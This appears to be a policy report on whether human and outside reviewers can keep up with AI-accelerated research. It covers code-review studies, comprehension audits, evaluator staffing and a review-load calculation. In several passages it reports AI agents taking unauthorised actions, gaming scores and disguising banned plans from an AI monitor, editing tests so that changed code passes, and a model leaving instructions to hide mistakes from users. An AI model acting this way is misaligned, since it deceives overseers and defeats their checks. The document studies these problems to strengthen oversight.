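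Reviewers may also lose their advantage over the systems they review. The iXBT article reports that OpenAI's staff still think they are better than AI at choosing which research ideas deserve attention, but that one pretraining specialist wasn't at all sure this would last. If the advantage disappears, a reviewer who disagrees with a model's plan will find it harder to know which of them is wrong. A question that one reviewer could have settled before might then need two or three.

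### Whether better models are easier to check

Checking may get easier as models improve. Many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step. A specialist only has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, without following the argument. If that takes one hour instead of 20, an expert can check 20 results in the time one used to take. A weaker model that couldn't write formal proofs would have left all of this work to people. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so those still need a full reading.

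Software has a weaker version of the same advantage, because a computer can run tests on code, but code can pass every test and still be poor. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers, the people who look after a software project, would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Reviewers could skip the changes that failed the tests, but they still had to read the rest.

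Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Models may therefore produce most of their extra output in the areas that take the least effort to check, which would keep the total review effort below what the volume suggests.

Automated checking helps less with the questions that matter most in a safety review. A computer can confirm that a change to the training code speeds up training and gives the same results on a set of tests, but not that the change has no harmful effect on the next model's goals, because nobody knows how to write that condition as something a program could verify. Someone could hide a weakness in code that is faster, passes its tests and has a correct proof attached.

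Better behaviour also reduces review work, but by less than it reduces the failure rate. MindStudio reports that Astra took unauthorised actions in 2 of 500 simulated cybersecurity runs, compared with 60 of 499 for an earlier configuration. Investigators have 58 fewer cases to explain, but two cases, unlike 60, are too few to show what tends to trigger the behaviour. Testers would need about 15,000 runs to collect 60 cases at the new rate, and someone would have to check that the monitor hadn't missed others.

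## How much of the review AI can do

If AI systems can write code and run experiments, they can also read the code and check the experiments. Review would then speed up along with research, and the growing volume of work would matter much less. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus takes this argument furthest, saying that AI should check what AI writes. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", because he thinks review works only when author and reviewer work at similar speeds. A careful developer writes a few hundred lines a day, which a colleague can read, but a language model writes that many in seconds. Reviewers who can't keep up burn out, cut corners and eventually approve work they haven't read.

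People can't read everything. Whether AI can replace them as reviewers depends on how many faults it misses and whether anyone can still tell when it misses one.

### Code review with AI

Software teams have gone furthest in handing review to AI, so they provide the best evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI tools, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends.

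Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate of the increase due to AI is 1.46-fold. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. To keep each reviewer's workload constant, AI would have had to take over about half of the human work on each pull request. Instead, the load per reviewer roughly doubled. People reviewed more changes in total but a smaller share of them, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

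| Share of pull requests that received | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and developers undo only the changes whose faults they notice. The measures also miss system failures and code that is hard to maintain. They would be even less informative about a company training AI models, where a flawed grader might cause no crash and show up only in the next model's behaviour.

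Other data show review time and defects rising. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers. As their teams moved from low to high AI use, median review time rose by 441.5%, and the defect rate per developer rose from 9% to 54%. In a sample of 470 changes, CodeRabbit found about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-assisted changes as in human ones. Osmani warns that both companies sell products in this market. Their findings are compatible with the flat rates at He's company, because Faros counted defects and incidents that He and colleagues couldn't see.

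The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, perhaps because the changes were narrower. Yet pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

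According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merges almost nothing without review. Among projects that do skip reviews, the rate of unreviewed merges for agents' work was 25% for bug fixes and 69% for changes to tests. Maintainers presumably see test changes as low-risk, but Osmani advises reading them more carefully than the code itself, because an agent can change what a program does and then alter the test to match.

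### Faults that author and reviewer share

AI reviewers find real problems. Osmani reports that Anthropic's review tool raised the share of the company's pull requests that get a substantive review from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong. These figures show that the tool's warnings are usually correct, but not how many faults it misses.

An experiment he cites suggests that a single AI reviewer misses many problems. An engineer ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests, and together they flagged 617 distinct places in the code. Of those places, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, and none by all four. Unless most of the flags were false alarms, each tool overlooked many problems that another found. This is a good reason to use several different reviewers, but copies of the same model, or models from one family, are likely to overlook the same problems.

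Suppose an AI author leaves a serious flaw in 1% of its changes. If the reviewer misses 10% of these flaws, one change in 1,000 gets through with a flaw. If the reviewer learned the same wrong assumptions as the author and misses 80% of them, eight in 1,000 get through. Adding a third copy of the model would hardly help, because it would have the same assumptions.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating alignment research could undermine it even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Many important alignment questions have no clear right answer, so people find it hard to supervise work on them. AI agents could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then be confident that the next model was safe when it wasn't, which is worse than knowing that the research had failed.

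### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Shared faults matter less when a computer can score the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks.

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to fix it in a small open model. Each copy worked through the same steps:

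1. It read earlier research and proposed a training method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.
3. An AI monitor checked its code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data.
4. It trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score on three to five benchmarks.
5. It shared the result with the other copies and started again.

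A method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one benchmark, and the researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. The methods they chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

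The experiment closest to building a successor had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one scored 65% on an automated audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The scores are close, but the audit covered only those ten failures.

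The agents also cheated, and AI monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for it. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI reviewer. Some did more than one of these. The researchers did not report any method produced by cheating as the best.

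The true rate could be higher, because Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating, and the same blind spot could affect every step. Reading all 1,601 short papers at 20 minutes each would take a person about 530 hours, and the reader would be checking only the agents' descriptions of their code. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying especially hard to avoid detection.

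People still chose the ten failures, validated the benchmarks and wrote the rules. An agent can't work on a failure that nobody has thought to measure. It would also learn slowly about failures that appear only after days of work, because it could no longer test an idea in half an hour. The researchers therefore worry that automated alignment research may progress more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

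### Which judgements stay with people

AI has taken over review work where people can describe the faults in advance. It makes a first pass through code, runs prepared tests, sorts changes by risk and searches agents' logs for known kinds of misbehaviour. In August, Anthropic's automated systems analysed a billion agent decisions, more than its staff could have read. Even at these tasks, AI has not been shown to be reliable, because published figures rarely include how many faults it misses in real work.

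People still decide whether a change is worth making, what to test for, and whether the evidence justifies continuing. Osmani gives two reasons. A model reviews the code in front of it and rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down, and a company can't hold a model accountable for a bad decision. Better models may notice more of these requirements, but companies still won't be able to hold them accountable.

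Keeping a person in charge is useful only if that person can act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, which requires enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to stop it. A reviewer who must approve 100 changes in a morning is responsible for them but has neither, and the approval record would look the same as if someone had read them all.

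Someone also has to decide how far to trust the AI reviewer. Asking another AI system raises the same question about that system, so at some point a person has to check a sample of the reviewer's work or test it on planted faults.

### Measuring oversight demand and supply

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research automation, many of which bear on this question. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the work needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. *Oversight achieved* is how much actually happens. A company with plenty of capacity can still achieve much less oversight than it needs if its reviewers are busy with other work.

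These are five of the metrics, with the paper's own view of how feasible each one is.

| Metric | Mainly measures | Feasibility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often monitors catch an AI told to sabotage research | Capacity | Low to moderate | Doesn't show whether an AI would try this unprompted |
| How researchers divide their time, tracked by software | Oversight achieved | Moderate | Time spent is a poor guide to quality |
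| Number and severity of real sabotage attempts | Demand | Low to moderate | Misses attempts that nobody detects |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Demand | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Defects in AI's work, sorted by how much review it had | Demand and oversight achieved | Low to moderate | Misses defects that nobody finds |

The last metric measures the gap most directly. A company would take a random sample of AI-written code and analyses, record how people had reviewed each item, and count the defects that turned up later. If defects became more common among items that had received the same amount of review, the work would need more oversight than before. At the company He and colleagues studied, this metric could have shown whether the changes that no human reviewed had more defects than the others.

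Most of these metrics show a problem only after it has developed. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves and might understate how much they had automated. A company could see all 14 metrics get worse and still have no agreed point at which to stop.

### Losing the skill to judge

The metrics also do not show whether the remaining reviewers understand what they are reading. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on how automation makes systems harder for people to oversee.

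In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average weren't significantly faster. The participants were learning something new, so the result may not apply to experts working on familiar systems. But when AI writes most of a company's code, even its experts must work with a lot of unfamiliar code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

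Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in open-source projects from 224 organisations. By mid-2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024 on pull requests with traceable AI use, and 46% as many on the rest. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI, so these reviews had become thinner rather than less common. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, though, because a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add.

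### Comprehension audits

Their proposed remedy is to test directly whether people understand the work they have approved. An auditor would examine a *contribution*, a piece of research for which a person or team is responsible, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution might include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much AI did.

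The process would work as follows:

1. Independent technical experts spend about two weeks learning the company's systems. They then follow its research from the inside.
2. They choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a lack of human review. They study the code, results and records without telling the team.
3. They notify the team at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the material for the audit.
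4. The people responsible explain the work in a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, much like an oral examination for a thesis. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.
5. The auditors grade the team, which can appeal.

To pass the audit, the team needs at least one person for each important aspect who can adequately answer questions about it. The audit requires deep understanding of the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its choices. For the findings and their analysis, good familiarity is enough. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers don't know.

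If the gaps are in less critical areas, the result is a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing them. A serious gap in an important area means failure, and the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases.

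A small sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a share *p* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. A 90% chance requires 22 audits at a failure rate of 10%, and 45 at 5%. Random audits are therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding a single dangerous change that nobody understood.

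In the suggested pilot, two auditors would carry out 22 audits over three months. This would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, excluding onboarding and arranging access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit. The company's share is small, but auditors need to be as qualified as the researchers they question. The pace could also be a problem. At two audits a week, the two auditors would complete ten in five weeks, roughly the average gap between Anthropic's three codenamed models. At a 10% failure rate, ten audits would have only a 65% chance of finding at least one failure.

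The audits would test whether a team understands its work, not whether the work is right. Under the proposed grading rules, a mistake in scientific judgement doesn't count as a failure, so a team could pass by clearly explaining how it made a change that harms the next model. Even so, audits could improve work that the auditors never see, because a team that might have to explain its work has a reason to read the code. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated systems more carefully.

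Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a frontier company. The pilot would carry no binding penalties, and one of its aims is to show that two auditors agree on at least 90% of their ratings. If it found no gaps, staff might understand their work, or the questions might be too easy. The company could help tell which by including a few contributions that an AI agent had written and nobody had read, since an audit that passed those would be too easy.

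## How many qualified outside reviewers there are

Comprehension audits would need auditors who are about as skilled as the researchers they question but don't work for the same company. Most other outside checks need the same kind of people. There are few of them, and evaluators, governments and developers all want to hire them.

### Growth at METR

A group of outside reviewers can grow slowly even when it has plenty of money, as METR has. It had about 30 people in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and 35 by August 3, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). In November, METR's website listed at least 25 technical staff, along with operations and policy staff.

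One large project can occupy much of a team this size. METR's November update on model capabilities, by Kinniment and colleagues, has eleven contributors, nearly a third of the August headcount, though some may have done only a little. Two of the eleven, Nikola Jurkovic and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had also co-written the October review of Anthropic's misalignment section. According to METR's *Updates*, the group also published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release that autumn, along with the results of a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring and a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report that covers automated research. METR's president also testified to the US Senate. With so few people doing so much, it's less surprising that a "relatively lightweight" review by three of them took almost ten weeks to appear.

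More money would not quickly increase the number of qualified reviewers. In late 2025, METR said it could use about $15 million in 2026, split evenly among its three main lines of work. By August 2026, it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Even if it paid everyone that much, $71 million would cover the salaries of 35 people for four years. Barnes told Business Insider that she would like the team to be many times larger, and that it is short of talent, not money.

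Some of METR's hiring also adds nobody new to the field. Its *Progress Report March* (2026) lists recruits from top PhD programmes, but also infrastructure contractors who became full-time employees, which only gives METR more of their time.

### The other evaluators

The same few groups test models for several developers. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, lists who tested what before release. Apollo Research looked for scheming, and the UK's AI Security Institute also tested for misalignment. METR covered automated research, sabotage and models that copy themselves without permission. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested for biological risks, and Pattern Labs tested hacking skills.

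The British institute is much larger than METR. By its own account it had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, though many do research instead of testing particular models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats an estimate from the film The AI Doc that more than 20,000 people work on building artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus specifically on AI safety. The second number is probably too low, since the British institute and METR together have more than 130 people and the developers have their own safety teams. But even a number several times larger would be a small fraction of the 20,000.

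Adding up the staff of all the reviewing bodies would also overstate their separate expertise. The British institute funds METR and partners with it, and the European AI Office, which supervises the largest models under EU law, pays METR for technical help in assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems. The EU therefore relies for this expertise partly on the same few dozen people as Anthropic and OpenAI.

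Shared tools can make a small group more productive. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. Other evaluators who use Hawk don't have to build their own system, but they still have to interpret the results.

### What a reviewer needs to know

Nobody is qualified to review every part of a frontier model. Testing whether a model can automate AI research requires experience of that research. Biological weapons tests need people who know which laboratory steps are difficult, and cyber tests need people who can recognise a new attack. Some work also requires a security clearance, because judging whether a model gives useful help with nuclear weapons may mean comparing its answers with state secrets. The already small number of qualified reviewers is therefore split between specialties, and a surplus of cyber experts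 wouldn't help with biology.

The required skill also depends on the type of review. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer ran its own tests from those that use independent methods. Checking the developer's work, as METR did in its review of the misalignment section, takes fewer people. Independent tests take longer but can find problems the developer never looked for. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

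Reviewers must also be able to keep secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators become more attractive targets as they get access to unreleased models and training data, and a group of 35 has to do some security work that a large company would leave to a dedicated department.

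Training new reviewers takes years. A student who starts a five-year PhD now would finish in late 2031, but the AI Futures forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers slow down. Experienced engineers from other fields and staff who leave the developers could learn faster.

### Experience and independence

Working at a frontier developer is probably the best training for reviewing one, but it creates conflicts of interest. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and Tom Cunningham, who led METR's economic study of recursive self-improvement, came from OpenAI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories, about 37 times METR's staff, signed an open letter warning that AI may be developing faster than people can control it. Even if only one in 20 of them had the right skills and was willing to leave, METR could almost triple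 in size.

Many of those recruits would have friends, former managers and perhaps shares at the company they were reviewing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR already lacks independence, and quotes its disclosure that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of the developers' staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would normally have too strong a conflict of interest to audit it, and that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under that standard.

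The comparison with accountants is fair, but accountancy has far more qualified people to choose from. If AI evaluation adopted the same rule now, the remaining reviewers would be more independent but often less able to tell when a developer's explanation was wrong. METR currently discloses conflicts that it can't remove and, as in the Anthropic assessment, has a colleague without the conflict check the work. That seems the better compromise while so few people can do the job, though it relies on METR recognising its own conflicts. Readers can compare METR with AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations that METR staff helped to write.

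Money creates a more obvious conflict of interest. METR accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, but it relies on free use of the companies' models. If that free use stopped, METR could buy access to public models but not to unreleased ones, so it depends more on the developers' permission than on the free use.

Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has closer commercial ties to the company. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two have had a joint business group since December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a rule that would disqualify Accenture. But Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, which leads the work,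 could bring in staff that the nonprofits don't have, so excluding Accenture would make the shortage worse.

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation", a company's tendency to find that its own work is fine. An evaluator that depends on the company for revenue offers less of that protection, however skilled its staff are.

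### The evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, in an essay calling on the industry to slow down, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Outlook India reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same.

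Anthropic moved first, and by October 15 six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

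These terms are better than those for METR's acceleration assessment, under which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. But a company may still regard a detail as valuable intellectual property when that same detail shows how dangerous a model is. Just before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. The day before the announcement, METR had called for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

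Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, they investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. The middle level gives them more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Only METR has the highest level. SecureBio, at the lowest level, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic is also in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

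Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people are far too few. "Employee-level access means employee-level volume," he says. The team has to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing its own tests, and he says it will spend most of its capacity keeping up. In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they reach but leave the rest unexamined. He would judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic adds embedded staff as its models become more capable.

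Placing outside reviewers inside AI developers would be hard. METR's spring risk report covered four developers. Putting six people in each would take 24 of the 25 technical staff listed on METR's website, leaving almost nobody to build new tests, investigate incidents or review a fifth company. METR also couldn't easily move the same six people from one company to the next, because developers might object to evaluators who had recently seen a rival's systems.

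### The evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, about nine weeks after Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators can get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, depending on what each evaluation needs. They can also talk to the researchers responsible.

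Apollo Research's project, with six people for four months, is the largest of the four whose size is known. If they all work full time, that is nearly four times the effort METR put into its acceleration assessment. Apollo will test four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI has some reason to ask for these tests, because it had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions for its later versions to hide mistakes from users, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

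The project had no known start date when OpenAI announced it. Even if the team had started that day, it would not finish until mid-March 2027. Findings about how a particular kind of training leads to deception would still be useful, because OpenAI could apply them to later models. A clean result for the models Apollo examined would lose its value sooner.

The table compares the arrangements at the two companies.

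| Evaluator | Company | Known scale | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Early stage | Model tests and simulated attacks | Anthropic pays for the work |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
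| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Covert subversion by models | Restrictions on using what staff say |
| METR | OpenAI | One training run | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Interpretability researchers, number unknown | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

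Blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short pilots, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the first task Amodei described. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which AI companies signed voluntarily in September, and does not mention Altman's promise.

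Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This safeguard is useful, but it protects readers more than employees, who may still hesitate to speak. Three safety researchers who worked closely on the METR investigation of the Hugging Face incident lost their jobs at OpenAI, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. All three regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a dispute with their former employer, but they also know better than most outsiders what an evaluator would need to see.

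OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include more models and information about how test results affect release decisions. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a broader assessment of monitoring, but not on its scope.

### Demand from new laws

Governments are starting to require outside reviews that companies have so far arranged voluntarily. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. If it covered five developers and each audit took as long as METR's 1,100-hour assessment of Anthropic, the audits would take 5,500 hours a year, or about three full-time people. Existing evaluators could do that if qualified people were free when the audits fell due, but a thorough audit of a whole company might take several times as long.

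An annual audit works better for checking a company's procedures than its models. Anthropic released seven main models between February and November 2026, so a yearly audit could cover several that customers no longer use. METR argues that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising for misalignment risk than assessing one model on its release date. It announced plans for such assessments in late 2025, and its spring risk report was the first.

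In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a more demanding rule for the United States. A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. If all seven of Anthropic's main releases had fallen under the rule, they would have required 28 assessments, half of them on loss of control and automated research, the subjects in which METR specialises.

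Other rules affect the supply of reviewers less directly. New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, is mainly a transparency law, so it gives outside experts more documents to read but doesn't require anyone to read them. In 2025, California's AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed giving independent organisations a role in certifying developers' safety practices. A register would help customers and regulators find auditors and check their credentials, and it could show how few there are, but it wouldn't train new ones. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice, so evaluators have to negotiate access case by case, which takes time they could spend on testing.

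### Inspectors in other industries

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against the company, because a large bank has a team of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

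For comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site and more than 100 across the country. They can call on specialists from the commission's regional offices. The programme began about 20 years after the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear plant opened in 1957.

There are six evaluators at Anthropic and two inspectors at a nuclear plant, but a reactor stays much the same for decades, so an inspector who learns how it works can use that knowledge for years. New inspectors typically train for a year or more before they qualify. If Anthropic kept releasing models every 38 days, its average from June to November, it would release nine or ten during a year of training, and some of what the trainee learned about the early ones would no longer apply.

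Aviation, Amodei's preferred model, has a partial answer to the shortage of inspectors. The US Federal Aviation Administration authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to do much of the certification work on its behalf, which gives it access to expertise it could never hire. But after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, investigators criticised the agency's supervision of the arrangement. For AI, Amodei would allow evaluation by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private evaluators would be more independent than a manufacturer's own staff, but the government would still need experts who could tell a good evaluation from a poor one, and it would have to recruit them from the same small group of qualified people.

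Amodei also expects a surge of AI-designed drugs to "jam or overload" the drug approval system in the United States and Europe, where candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through. He proposes accepting faster methods, such as computer simulation in place of some experiments. A regulator of AI under the same pressure would be tempted to do the same, but it would then be relying on AI systems to help judge other AI systems.

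## Calculating whether review can keep up

Whether six embedded evaluators are enough, or sixty, depends on how much work each generation brings them and how soon the next one arrives. One condition concerns people's hours:

review load = (hours per generation × developers) ÷ (reviewers × weekly hours × weeks in the interval)

The load has to stay at or below 1. For each verdict to arrive before the next generation does, the review latency must also be shorter than the succession interval. A company can meet one condition and fail the other, either because its reviews take too long despite plenty of reviewers or because it runs out of reviewer hours even though each review is quick.

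### How many reviewers a generation needs

METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration took two and a half people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, and covered one broad question. A full review of a generation would also have to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, covert sabotage, the quality of the alignment tests and more. If there are ten such questions and each takes as much work, one generation needs 275 person-weeks, or 11,000 hours at 40 hours a week.

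| Succession interval | Reviewers for one developer | Reviewers for five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 11 | 53 |
| 12 weeks | 23 | 115 |
| 7 weeks | 39 | 196 |
| 2 weeks | 138 | 688 |

Halving the interval between generations doubles the number of reviewers needed. If each of Anthropic's three codenamed models was a generation, and the gap between them was the middle estimate of about five and a half weeks, Anthropic alone would need 50 reviewers.

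The ten questions are an assumption, and the true number could be much higher or lower. METR's lighter review of Anthropic's misalignment section had three authors. If each spent a week on it, ten such reviews would take 30 person-weeks, and five people could do them every seven weeks. Apollo Research's project at OpenAI involved six people for four months, or about 104 person-weeks if they worked full time. Ten projects of that size every seven weeks would need 149 people. How much review is enough also depends partly on values. Chan and colleagues track changes in oversight demand but leave its absolute level open, because people disagree about how much speed or money to give up for more oversight.

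### Why hiring doesn't fix latency

An 11-week review fits easily into a 26-week interval. At a seven-week interval, the next generation arrives four weeks before the verdict. At a two-week interval, the company has replaced the model five times before the verdict arrives. The 138 reviewers in the table keep the load at 1, so no backlog builds up, but each verdict still covers a model five generations behind the newest one.

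The company needs the extra reviewers because reviews overlap. Each generation occupies 25 reviewers for 11 weeks. With a new generation every two weeks, five or six are under review at once, which takes about 138 reviewers on average (5.5 × 25). With a new generation every seven weeks, the number under review alternates between one and two, so the 39 reviewers in the table are an average. The company would need 50 in the busiest weeks, or it would have to delay some of the questions.

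Larger teams could shorten each review somewhat. Suppose a team of ten, instead of two and a half, can answer a question in six weeks. That would satisfy the latency condition at a seven-week interval, but it would require 100 reviewers and would still fail at a two-week interval.

The latency condition is stricter if the verdict is supposed to influence how the company trains the next model, because the verdict has to arrive before the training run starts. In the earlier illustration, a developer with 16 weeks of research and 10 weeks of training and testing could just about use an 11-week review. If AI doubles the speed of research, the interval falls to 18 weeks, which is still longer than the review. But the next run starts after eight weeks, three weeks before the verdict arrives.

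### How a backlog grows

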